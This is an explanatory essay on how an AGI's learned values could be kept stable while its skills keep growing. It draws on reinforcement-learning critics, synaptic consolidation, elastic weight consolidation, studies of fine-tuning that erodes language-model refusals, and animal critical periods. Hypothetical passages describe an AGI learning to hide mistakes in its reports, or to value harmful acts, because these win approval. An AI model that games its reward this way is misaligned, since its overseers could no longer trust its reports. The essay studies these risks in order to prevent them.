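Target networks and delayed policy updates would not keep an agent's values where its designers set them. A target network keeps old value estimates for a while, but then becomes a copy of the current critic. If the critic learns to assign high value to hiding mistakes because doing so wins approval, the target network will assign it high value a few thousand updates later. Delayed policy updates slow the actor, whereas a safety-minded designer would want to slow the critic.

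### How people and animals set the rate

Brains also vary how fast they learn values, which seems to make their estimates more accurate. Suppose a café's quality changes a little between visits, and each visit gives a noisy impression of it. If the typical change between visits is a tenth as large as the noise, the best step size for tracking the quality is about 0.1. If the change is as large as the noise, the best step size is about 0.62. If the quality never changes, the best step size shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate.

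In a 2007 experiment, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. The chances of reward stayed constant in one stretch and kept reversing in another. People gave more weight to each new outcome when the chances were changeable, much as an ideal statistical learner would. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked how changeable the task was.

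Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues found a related pattern in monkeys in 2019. The monkeys chose between options whose payoffs shifted over time, and their choices fitted a mixture of fast and slow learning. The mixture also explained why they departed from the matching law, a well-known rule for how animals divide their effort between options. Earlier researchers had treated such departures as a failing.

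Both experiments concern estimates of which option brings rewards, and a person or a monkey can revise those within a session. They don't show how quickly anyone revises a value such as a dislike of cruelty. But they suggest a problem for a brain-like AGI that sets its learning rate in the same way. It would learn values slowly when the world was stable and faster when the world became unpredictable. New technology could make the world unpredictable, and Byrnes expects it to make the reward signals unreliable too. The AGI would then need to learn values quickly to keep them accurate, just when over-updating was most dangerous.

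### Networks that update at several speeds

Recent language-model research has produced networks whose parts are designed to learn at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, has only two speeds. Its attention layers respond at once to every new piece of text, while its feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, don't change after release.

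Behrouz and colleagues replace each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks. Each block collects its error signals for a set number of steps before updating, so a block that waits 500 steps updates a tenth as often as one that waits 50. If new learning overwrites something in a fast block, the slower blocks may still hold it, and training can pass it back. They also suggest starting the blocks from an already trained model, with a learning rate that controls how far each block can move from that start, so that a block with a rate near zero barely changes.

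In one test, language models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, first separately and then one after the other. An ordinary model that learned only from the text in front of it did much worse when the languages came in sequence. Even then, a model with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language alone. In another test, on long documents, performance fell when the slowest block updated more often. The gains were smaller on common-sense reasoning, where average accuracy fell from 58.1 to 57.3 per cent when Behrouz and colleagues removed the multi-speed blocks from their full design.

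Behrouz and colleagues motivate the design partly with brain waves, since researchers associate slow rhythms with memory consolidation. The analogy is loose because a rhythm's frequency is not the speed at which connections change. A better precedent is older work on networks with fast and slow weights, which the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) links to Nested Learning. The survey treats the speed of updates as something designers should control, along with their size and scope.

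This research shows that a network can learn new material while some of its parameters change slowly, which supports part of the premise that an agent can keep learning while its values stay the same. But the learning rate is set for each block regardless of what the block stores, and the language models learn by predicting the next word, with no separate critic. Someone who put a critic's readout into a slow block would still have to stop the readout from drifting towards the reward function.

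### Whether skills can improve under a frozen critic

A critic with a learning rate of zero is the extreme case of a slow critic and directly tests the premise about skill. The actor's learning signal is still δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), but V no longer changes. Suppose the skier's critic froze in her first week, when the top of the easy run was worth 0.4 and the top of the steep run −0.5. When she chooses between them at the lift station, with γ = 0.9 and r = 0, the signal is 0.36 − V(station) for the easy run and −0.45 − V(station) for the steep one. An error in V(station) matters little because it shifts both signals equally. But because of the error in the steep run's value, her actor will keep learning to avoid that run however well she skis.

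Her technique can still improve, because the pleasure of a clean turn during a run is a reward r that her actor can learn from directly. An agent with a frozen critic can therefore improve where reward closely follows the action, but not where it has to learn that some situation has become worth reaching.

The same r weakens the protection. Suppose the designers of the report-writing AGI freeze its critic before it learns to hide mistakes. An honest report brings an average signal of 0.8 − V(s), and one that hides mistakes brings 0.95 − V(s), so the actor will still learn to hide them. The reward function has trained the AGI's habits directly, bypassing its values. To prevent this, the designers would have to remove r from the actor's signal and train the actor on the frozen values alone. The AGI could then improve only in ways that already score well under its frozen values.

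Byrnes answers that planning can do much of what value updates would otherwise do. The skier's world model now includes that she can get down the steep run without falling. If she imagines the whole descent, she foresees the pleasure in it, and she can choose the run even though the stored value of being at the top is still negative. Habits need value updates, but an agent could in principle plan afresh each time, and Byrnes concludes that limits on value learning are compatible with very powerful AGI.

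Chess offers some support for this. A program with a fixed formula for scoring positions plays better when it looks more moves ahead, so its skill grows although its values stay the same. But it still needs the formula to judge the positions where its search stops, because it can't follow every line to the end of the game. An AGI that ran a research project for years would stop its search very far from the end. It would need a sense of which intermediate results were promising, and in a new field it could hardly have that sense from the start. People get it through experience, by learning the value of situations. Planning also takes time, and a surgeon or a driver often has to act before finishing a long plan.

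Byrnes's fallback is to let the agent learn such values but keep them too weak to outweigh the important ones. Limiting each value's weight isn't enough, because a readout adds up the contributions of all the values. Suppose the designers give human flourishing a weight of 10 and allow no other weight to exceed 0.1. A plan that strongly involves 150 minor attractions can score 15 points from them and beat a plan that scores 10 for flourishing. The designers would have to cap the total as well. If all the other values together can add or subtract at most c, they can reverse a choice only when the two plans' scores for flourishing differ by less than 2c.

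With c = 1, minor values could decide which of two similar plans was more convenient but could not outweigh a large loss of flourishing. Byrnes does not estimate how large c must be for an agent to be skilled. The cap also works only if the weight on flourishing stays at 10 while the other weights keep learning.

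## Protecting the parameters that carry values

Designers would have to keep the weight on human flourishing near 10 while the critic's other weights keep changing. Brains and artificial networks have a similar problem with skills and memories, which new learning tends to overwrite. *Consolidation* is any process that makes a learned change harder to overwrite.

### Synapses with fast and slow parts

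A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and its strength plays much the same role as a weight in an artificial network. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen and the small bumps they sit on grow. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which the enlarged bumps lasted for months while the mouse learned other things. When experimenters erased them, the mouse lost the skill. So the brain seems to hold some connections steady while others change, at least for skills.

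It is less obvious how a synapse can be stable and still learn. Suppose every synapse is either weak or strong, and each new memory switches some of them. If synapses switch easily, new memories soon erase old ones, and the number of memories a network can hold grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. If they rarely switch, capacity grows with the square root of that number, but each memory leaves only a faint trace.

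In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed that a synapse has hidden internal states as well as a strength. In their *cascade model*, a synapse is either weak or strong, but each strength has a series of states that are harder and harder to leave. An event that would strengthen an already strong synapse moves it into a more stable state, so a connection that experience has confirmed several times needs a lot of contrary experience to flip. Memories then fade roughly along a power law. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains that this keeps them readable for much longer than exponential fading would.

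Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid, and weakening it removes liquid. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before it, and the tubes get narrower along the row, so a change passes quickly into the second beaker and very slowly into the last. Liquid also flows back, so if something drains the first beaker, the later ones gradually refill it.

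In the cascade model, the trace of a memory shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the event, and in the beaker model it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. After 100 units of time, a hundredth of the original trace remains in the cascade model and a tenth in the beaker model. The beaker model also benefits more from a larger network. According to the formulas in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017), going from 1 million synapses to 100 million makes memories last 10 times as long in the cascade model and about 75 times as long in the beaker model.

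If the woman on Mill Street stored her liking for the café in synapses like these, years of good visits would have filled the deep beakers. One bad bun would lower her liking for a while, but most of it would come back. Months of bad buns would drain the deep beakers. Benna and Fusi calculated memory lifetimes for random, unrelated memories, whose effects on a synapse tend to cancel out. A flawed reward function keeps changing synapses in the same direction, so multi-state synapses would slow over-updating without stopping it. They would also protect whatever the agent had experienced most often, even if it wasn't worth protecting.

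### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wanted an artificial network to protect the weights that mattered most for what it had already learned. Their method is *elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC. The network learns an old task and ends with parameters θ*. When it goes on to a new task, it minimises

L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

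where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, meaning the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The sum adds a penalty for moving each parameter θ_i away from its old value. F_i is the *importance weight*, which says how strongly the penalty holds that parameter, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Each parameter behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with a stiffer spring on the parameters that matter more.

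For example, suppose a network has two parameters, both at 1 after the old task, with F = (10, 0.1) and λ = 1. The new task has a loss of ½θ² for each parameter, which pulls both towards 0. Training therefore minimises ½θ² + ½F(θ − 1)² for each parameter. Its slope, θ + F(θ − 1), is zero when θ = F/(1 + F), so the important parameter settles at 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and the unimportant one at 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09.

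The table compares this with learning the new task without protection and with giving both parameters a spring of the same average stiffness, 5.05. In every row, damage to the old task is ½ΣF_i(θ_i − 1)², calculated with the true importance weights.

| Protection | Parameters afterwards | Loss on new task | Damage to old task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs | 0.83 and 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
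| EWC | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

EWC beats equal springs on both tasks, because it lets the second parameter go where the new task wants it.

For anyone who wants stable values, EWC has an advantage over a small learning rate, because a spring changes where the parameter ends up, not just how fast it gets there. A strong enough pull can still move the parameter. If the new task pulled a hundred times as hard, the important parameter would settle at 10/110, which is also about 0.09. Designers also have to leave the springs tied to the original values. If they re-tied each spring to wherever its parameter settled after each new task, and kept no record of the older position, the important parameter would be down to 0.39 after ten tasks with the original, weaker pull. Kirkpatrick and colleagues avoid this by keeping a penalty for every earlier task.

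*Continual Learning* (2020) gives the usual method for calculating the importance weights from the network's behaviour on the old task. The engineer runs the trained network on examples from that task, samples an answer from the probabilities it assigns, and calculates how much a small change in each parameter would change the answer's log probability. The importance weight F_i is the average of the square of this number, so it is large when a small change to parameter i would greatly change the network's answers.

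The reasoning behind the recipe is Bayesian. If A is the old data and B the new data, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The old data appear only in p(θ | A), the probability of each parameter setting given what the network saw before. This distribution is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on θ*, with F_i setting how narrow the curve is along each parameter. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the spring penalty. The approximation holds only near θ* and ignores the combined effects of parameters.

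Calculating F exactly takes a lot of computation when a network has many possible outputs, according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021). A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, so engineers estimate F from a sample. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

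Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With an equal penalty for changing any weight, it forgot less but couldn't learn the new task properly. With EWC, it learned a long sequence of tasks, and its error rate rose only a little.

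Their second test used deep Q-networks, which act on learned values, so it is closer to the problem of protecting values. Each agent played ten Atari games in a random order, returning to each several times. Human-level play on every game would have given a total score of 10. Agents trained without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, so their total stayed below 1, while agents trained with EWC learned several.

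The agents had other help, including a separate store of recent experience for each game and a few game-specific parameters. The games' scoring rules also never changed, so nothing in the experiment pushed an agent to replace a correct estimate with one its designers would dislike.

### What the importance weights miss

Other methods measure a parameter's importance differently. *Synaptic intelligence*, which Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli introduced in 2017, keeps a running total during training of how much each parameter's movement reduced the loss, and divides it by the square of the total distance the parameter moved. It therefore needs no separate measuring stage. *Memory-aware synapses*, from Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues in 2018, measures how much the network's output changes when each parameter changes slightly. This doesn't require correct answers, so engineers can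 use unlabelled data, including data from after the network's release.

All three methods measure importance on some set of data, so they give almost no protection to a value that those data never exercise. For example, suppose the critic's readout is V = w·φ and its prediction errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Then F_i is the average of φ_i² over the measuring data, which depends on how often and how strongly feature i was present, but not on the weight w_i.

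Suppose designers measure importance while their AGI writes office reports. One of its features stands for a person being under threat, with a weight of −100. Nobody threatens anybody in the reports, so the feature's average square is 0 and EWC doesn't penalize changes to its weight. The weight stays at −100 as long as the feature is absent from new learning. But if the AGI later discovers that kidnapping people's families wins approval, prediction errors will push the weight up, with no penalty to hold it back. Designers would probably most want to keep strong values about rare situations, which EWC protects least.

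More data helps only up to a point. If a feature appears in one example in a thousand, a sample of 200 examples has an 82% chance of missing it. Designers could add staged threats to the data used for measurement, but this protects only against dangers they have thought of.

Penalties weighted by importance can leave firmly established behaviour poorly protected. Suppose a network chooses between refusing and complying, and refuses with probability p. The importance of the internal score that drives this choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided, about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it refuses 99.99% of the time. The low importance is correct close to the old parameters, where a small change in the score hardly affects a near-certain refusal. But a large change could reverse the refusal, and the weak penalty would do little to prevent it.

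Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related error in their own agents. They added noise to the weights of an agent trained on Breakout, but only in directions that, according to F, would not affect the output. The agent still played worse, and they concluded that EWC was too confident that some parameters didn't matter.

### Keeping a language model's refusals

Chatbot developers already have to protect something like a value during later learning. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, and then they or their customers often *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. A chatbot has no separate critic, and a refusal is more like an actor's habit than a value, but the practical question is the same: whether a learned disposition can survive while the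 system learns something else.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (*Unforgotten Safety*, 2025) treated refusal as the old task and the customer's task as the new one. They trained LLaMA2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or computer code, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

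Besides EWC, the study tested methods that keep some of the old safety examples. *A-GEM* is a form of gradient projection. At each step, it compares the change that would improve performance on the new task with the change that would improve performance on the stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part from the new-task change. For example, if the new-task change is (1, −1) and the safety change is (0, 1), A-GEM changes the parameters by (1, 0). *Dark experience replay* (DER) stores the model's original outputs on the safety examples and keeps training the model to reproduce them.

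| Method | Harmful requests answered after maths training | Maths score | Coding score after code training | Harmful requests answered when 10% of the maths data was harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 20.7 | 76.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.5 | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 20.7 | 16.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 18.9 | 2.3% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) failed to prevent most of the safety damage from the maths training, and in the coding test it made the model lose more than half of its new skill. The methods that checked the model's behaviour on stored examples did far better with only 250 safety examples, though they lowered its maths score by two or three points.

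In the last column, the fine-tuning data contain examples of the model obeying harmful requests, so the new task directly opposes the old one. This case is much closer to over-updating. A-GEM's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 16.6%, while DER's was only 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful. However, DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, 14.4% compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

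A method called *learning without forgetting* holds the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before, without keeping any safety examples. It worked about as well as DER when 10% of the data was harmful, but at 20% the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests. Repeatedly training on examples of the right behaviour seems to matter when more of the data is harmful.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, draws the same distinction in general terms, between *alignment forgetting*, in which good behaviour fades, and *alignment conflict*, in which two norms require incompatible things. Most existing methods deal only with forgetting, and the survey calls continual alignment the least studied of the three stages of training it covers. A penalty that keeps parameters near a reference setting cannot settle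 which preferences should win, because someone has to choose the reference.

The survey also compares methods on a small model, T5-Large, trained on long sequences of language tasks. Plain sequential training caused 40 points of forgetting. EWC reduced this only to 28, while O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small set of added weights and keeps the sets from overlapping, reduced it to 9.

### Choosing what to protect and what to learn from

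Like EWC, gradient projection depends on its reference examples. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient projection as a way to protect a model's general abilities, rather than its values, while training it to be safer. They computed which directions of parameter change would affect performance on a few hundred reference examples and removed those directions from every safety update.

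Ordinary safety training on examples of good answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of short factual questions from 3.33 to 0.79. With projection, the score was 3.61. Training with projection also raised the model's score for resisting harmful requests from 44.8 to 87.4, slightly less than the 90.5 it reached without projection. Projection lengthened the training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

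The results depended on the choice of reference examples. In a second kind of safety training, which used pairs of better and worse answers, the factual score was 1.57 without projection. Protecting only helpfulness raised it to 1.94, and protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.17. Protecting both gave 3.35 and also the best score on a test of helpful and honest behaviour. When Sun and colleagues computed the protected directions once and never updated them, the factual score was 1.50, no better than with no protection. The guarantee holds only for small changes around the current parameters, so a protected direction goes out of date as the rest of the network changes.

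In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) filtered the training data instead of protecting particular parameters. They measured the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on that example would change the model. Examples with large gradients did the most harm to refusals, so Bach and colleagues trained on only the 20% of examples whose gradient sizes were closest to the middle of the range.

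Three models were fine-tuned on four tasks in a row, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The figures are averages over the stages of training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, ordinary | With EWC | With selected examples | Average task score, ordinary | With selected examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.4% | 10.2% | 59.1 | 60.9 |
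| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.2% | 18.3% | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 54.2 | 58.1 |

The selection did not reduce skill on average, though training took about one and a half times as long. The safety figures varied a good deal from stage to stage, especially for LLaMA. The table shows that EWC made LLaMA slightly safer, although Bach and colleagues write that it made the model less safe. EWC did worse than ordinary fine-tuning only on a second, broader set of attacks, with 31.0% against 27.8%.

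These studies draw on earlier research that described a model's safe parameter settings as a basin, flat inside with steep edges. This could help explain why EWC performed poorly. Small changes inside a flat basin have little effect on refusals, so the importance weights would be small and would not show how close the edge was. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

It is also uncertain why large gradients do harm. Bach and colleagues suspect that these gradients pull the model back towards its state before safety training, but the correlations they found were modest and appeared only in the last layer. The examples they filtered out were mostly short answers, averaging under 12 word fragments, whereas the chat models had learned to give longer replies. So the method may work by removing a mismatch in style that happens to damage refusals.

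Ignoring every experience that produces a large gradient would be risky for a lifelong agent. In a critic, a large gradient usually comes with a large prediction error. An agent that followed this rule might keep its values, but it would also fail to notice changes in its world, such as the old baker leaving.

### Freezing the parameters that matter

The simplest protection is to freeze the important parameters by setting their learning rate to zero. In 2024 Boyi Wei and colleagues, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched chat models for the parameters that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general usefulness. Removing these parameters, about 3% of the total, broke the refusals but left the models' other abilities largely intact. But when they froze these parameters instead, fine-tuning the rest with little compute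 could still undo the models' safety training.

Finding the parameters a behaviour depends on was therefore not enough to preserve it. This is probably because a network's output depends on all its parameters together, so fine-tuning can change the inputs to the frozen parameters or bypass them. Chen and colleagues still consider a modular design promising, with safety constraints in frozen layers and changeable preferences in small added modules, but they don't report testing it. A model designed this way from the start might keep its safety behaviour in one place more reliably than a model where researchers have to find it after training, but the added modules would still affect the output.

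The same thing can happen in a critic with a single readout. Suppose designers freeze the weight on flourishing at 10. People who flourish are nearly always free to criticise the AGI, and that freedom lowers its approval. If the unprotected weight on that freedom falls to −10, a plan with both scores 0, although the weight on flourishing hasn't changed. The cap c on all the other values together would limit this. Designers can impose such a cap on a critic whose weights they can list, but a chatbot has no separate list of values, so they would first have to find out what to cap.

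## Critical periods, and whether values have them

A *critical period* is a limited stretch of development in which experience shapes a brain circuit far more strongly than it does later. The sharp drop in learning when it ends is the closest natural parallel to a designer setting α to zero on a certain date. If values have critical periods, an animal could keep gaining knowledge and skill for years after some of its values had settled, as the premise about skill requires.

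Many researchers use *sensitive period* for a milder version of a critical period, in which early experience has an especially strong effect but later experience can still change the circuit. Others use the two terms interchangeably.

Both differ from *entrenchment*, in which something is hard to change because of what the learner already knows. Suppose a woman's liking for her café is the average of all her visits. Her hundredth visit moves it by only a hundredth of the gap between what she expected and what she got, but her first visit to a new café still counts in full. If a critical period for liking cafés had closed when she was twenty, she would learn little from either place. Giving the learner something new therefore distinguishes entrenchment from a closed critical period.

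Outside a laboratory, it is often difficult to tell whether an early experience had a lasting effect because of the person's age. In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander describes a man in his thirties who has refused tomatoes since a cherry tomato burst in his mouth when he was very young. Children may make larger updates than adults, so one bad tomato could push a child's opinion further than any adult experience can push it back. Or the man may hate each new tomato because he expects to. This is the "trapped prior" behind lasting phobias, and it can start at any age. Alexander leans towards a combination of the two, but still finds such cases mysterious because he got over a childhood scare at a beach, where he thought he would drown.

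### How the visual cortex opens and closes a window

Neuroscientists know most about the critical period for *ocular dominance*, the degree to which neurons in the visual cortex respond to one eye more than the other. In a mouse, each half of the primary visual cortex responds about twice as strongly to the eye on the opposite side of the head as to the eye on the same side. According to *Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity*, closing one eye for several days during a window of about ten days, starting around day 20 after birth, shifts the neurons' responses towards the open eye. This can leave the closed eye with permanently poor vision (amblyopia). Temporarily losing the use of an eye in adulthood does much less harm, or none. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began this research in the 1960s.

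The window opens when a group of inhibitory neurons matures. These cells contain the protein parvalbumin, fire quickly and quieten the neurons around them by releasing the chemical messenger GABA. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that mice lacking an enzyme for making GABA don't enter the critical period at the normal age. Benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen GABA's effect, restore plasticity in these mice and open the window early in normal ones. The timing therefore depends on the state of the circuit, and age matters because the circuit usually matures on schedule.

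Several mechanisms, which *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* calls molecular brakes, then close the window. As the parvalbumin cells mature, *perineuronal nets*, which are meshes of proteins and attached sugar chains, form around their cell bodies and nearest branches. Signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, act on the Nogo receptor and limit rewiring. The protein Lynx1 binds to receptors for the messenger acetylcholine and alters the balance between excitation and inhibition.

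When experimenters remove some of these brakes in adult animals, for example with an enzyme that breaks down the nets, closing an eye shifts the neurons' responses again. Some drugs also seem to reopen critical periods. The adult cortex has kept much of its ability to change, but the brakes hold it back. Calling the nets a brake is a simplification, though, because their main sugar is also needed for the critical period to open, as *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* reports.

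This critical period shapes what an animal can see, so it concerns the representation φ in the formula V = w·φ. Evidence about values has to come from experiments on what animals approach and avoid.

### Learning whom to follow

A newly hatched chick follows the first conspicuous moving object it sees, which in nature is usually its mother, and becomes attached to it. This is called *filial imprinting*. The urge to follow something is innate, but experience determines what the chick follows.

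In one set of experiments, researchers kept chicks in the dark after hatching and then trained them for two hours with a rotating yellow Lego block. They then let each chick walk towards either the yellow block or a red one, and measured its preference as the time it spent near the yellow block minus the time it spent near the red one. Chicks trained during their first three days preferred yellow, but chicks kept in the dark until day 4 did not.

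The thyroid hormone T3 controls much of this timing. Its level in the brain peaks around hatching and rises again during training. Blocking the enzyme that produces T3 in the brain impaired imprinting. Injecting T3 half an hour before training allowed chicks to imprint on day 4 or day 6, when the window has normally closed, but had little effect on day 8 or day 10. In a later study, *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, interfering with thyroid hormone production before the chicks hatched also impaired imprinting.

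Chicks that had imprinted on one object on day 1 could learn a second on day 4 without forgetting the first. A single injection of the thyroid hormone T3 on day 1, with no training, left chicks able to imprint on day 8. The window for imprinting seems to close mainly in chicks that have neither the experience nor the hormone in time. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* describes an older view, in which imprinting is a self-terminating process that can last a few days longer if no suitable object appears. Because of this flexibility, many researchers now speak of a sensitive period for imprinting.

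It is also unclear whether the chick learns a value. The chick might place a fixed, innate value on "mother" and learn only what its mother looks like. In that case w never changed, and the window limited the learning of φ. The time a chick spends near a block would be the same either way.

### When a painful smell becomes attractive

Infant rats can't yet see or hear, and they find their mother by smell. In 2000 Regina Sullivan and colleagues reported that very young pups come to prefer an odour that experimenters paired with a mild electric shock. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that this happens with shocks of 0.5 milliamps until about day 10 after birth. After that, the same pairing teaches the pups to avoid the odour and freeze when they smell it.

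A more recent experiment, reported in *Sexually dimorphic effects of early life stress in rat pups*, shows that the pairing of smell and shock itself matters. One group of pups smelled peppermint together with a predictable shock, a second received shocks at unpredictable times, and a third received only the smell. In a Y-shaped maze, the first group clearly preferred the arm that smelled of peppermint, while the other two had no preference.

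The change around day 10 depends on the amygdala, a brain region that mammals need to learn fear. Pain signals also reach the amygdala in younger pups, but they don't change its connections as they would in an older animal. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* attributes this to low levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rather than to an immature amygdala. Older pups don't learn to avoid the odour if a drug silences their amygdala during the pairing.

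The mother's presence also matters around the time of the change. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes how pups learned to avoid the odour if they received the pairing without their mother, but to prefer it if she was beside them. Her presence lowered their corticosterone. When experimenters restored the hormone, even just in the amygdala, the pups learned avoidance despite her presence.

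*From circuits to behavior* notes that a strong shock or an illness can teach rat pups avoidance even in the first week. Pups also learn a good deal from mild shocks, but before day 10 they become attracted to a smell paired with the shock, and after that they learn to fear it. The early attraction probably helps a helpless animal that has to stay close to its mother, even if she hurts it. But it would be a poor value to make permanent, as a designer would do by freezing a rat's values on day 9.

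The effect of the mother's presence resembles the conditional learning that Byrnes proposes for the brain's detector of people. In both, an innate signal controls whether a circuit learns from an event, and in the mother's case experimenters have changed the signal and observed a different result. But corticosterone determines which circuit learns and doesn't hold existing values in place.

### Social reward in adolescent mice

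Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, looked for a critical period in something closer to a learned value. They recorded where each mouse spent its time during 30 minutes in a box with a different kind of bedding in each half. The mouse then lived with its cage mates for 24 hours on one bedding and alone for 24 hours on the other, before returning to the box for another 30 minutes. If it now spent more time on the bedding it had shared with its cage mates, it had learned that the bedding was worth approaching.

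Nardou and colleagues tested mice at 14 ages, from day 21 to day 112, using each mouse at only one age. In more than 300 males, the learned preference was strongest at day 42, around sexual maturity, and then declined. They place the end of the critical period at day 98.

The results for females were less clear. Their preference was statistically reliable at nearly every age up to day 77 and at no age from day 84 on, but it was not reliable at day 42, when the males' preference peaked. Under one of the two scoring methods, the overall change with age also fell just short of statistical significance.

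Adult mice could still learn what to value from other rewards. When Nardou and colleagues paired a bedding with cocaine, 98-day-old mice came to prefer it as strongly as 42-day-old mice did, at each of three doses. The social decline matched a change in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, where the hormone oxytocin weakens certain connections between neurons. This weakening was much smaller in brain slices from 90-day-old males than in slices from 40-day-old males. A similar weakening through serotonin was equally strong at both ages. The comparison used only eight cells from the younger mice and six from the older, but it suggests that age limits one way of learning values but not others.

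A weaker preference could mean that adults learn less from company or that they enjoy it less. In the simplest case, a bedding starts with a value of zero and has a value of αr after one pairing, where α is the learning rate and r is the reward. If α is 0.5 and r is 1, the value is 0.5. It drops to 0.1 if either α falls to 0.1 or r falls to 0.2 while the other stays the same. Nardou and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between mice become less playful and more hostile as they mature, and that their test measures dislike of isolation as well as liking for company. The change in the nucleus accumbens makes a fall in α plausible but doesn't rule out a fall in r.

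The experiment also measured only whether mice could form a new preference. It did not test whether preferences formed in adolescence last or whether adults can lose them, which would matter most to a designer who wants stable values.

### Fear that experience can no longer erase

Experiments on fear test whether an old value can be removed. A rodent that hears a tone just before a shock learns to freeze at the tone. If it then hears the tone many times without a shock, it freezes less and less, a process called *extinction*. In adults the fear tends to return, either after some time or when the animal goes back to where it received the shocks, but in rats younger than three weeks it does not.

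Nadine Gogolla, Andreas Lüthi and colleagues explained the difference in *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009), which showed that perineuronal nets form in the amygdala at the age when fears become resistant to erasure. When they used an enzyme to break down the nets in adult animals, fears the animals learned afterwards could be erased. According to *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS*, the enzyme worked if the mice received it before they learned the fear, but not if they received it between learning and extinction. The nets therefore seem to affect how the brain first stores a fear.

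The enzyme breaks down sugar chains throughout the tissue, so the effect might not have come from the nets. Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, avoided this problem by using mice that lack the protein Crtl1. These mice have the normal total amount of the sugar-bearing molecules, but fewer of them condense into nets. Ten such mice and ten normal ones learned the fear equally well and then went through two days of extinction training. The mice with weakened nets lost their fear faster.

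A week later, the normal mice froze at the tone again, and the mice with weakened nets froze much less. The difference lasted at least 42 days, although in the original box it showed only for the first two of four tones. Without extinction, both groups remembered the fear equally well nine days after learning it, so weakened nets didn't simply make the mice forget. The mice with weakened nets had lacked the protein since birth, in other brain regions as well as the amygdala, so the experiment can't show that the amygdala's nets alone were responsible.

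Adult mice evidently still learn during extinction, but they store what they learn differently. Suppose a tone has a value of −1 after the shocks. Extinction in a young animal might raise that value to −0.1, and the animal would then be calm wherever it heard the tone. An adult would keep the −1 and learn a separate value of +0.9 that applies mostly where the extinction happened. There the total is −0.1 and the adult is calm too, but elsewhere the total is close to −1 and the adult is afraid of the tone again.

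The adult mouse is the clearest case of a mature brain protecting a learned value while still learning about the same thing. The drawback is that the adult kept a fear that had stopped being useful. An AGI with a similar design might preserve an early value permanently and store later lessons as additions to it. Designers would still need to limit the additions, because in the adult mouse they can cancel the old value wherever they apply.

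### Why closing a window might pay

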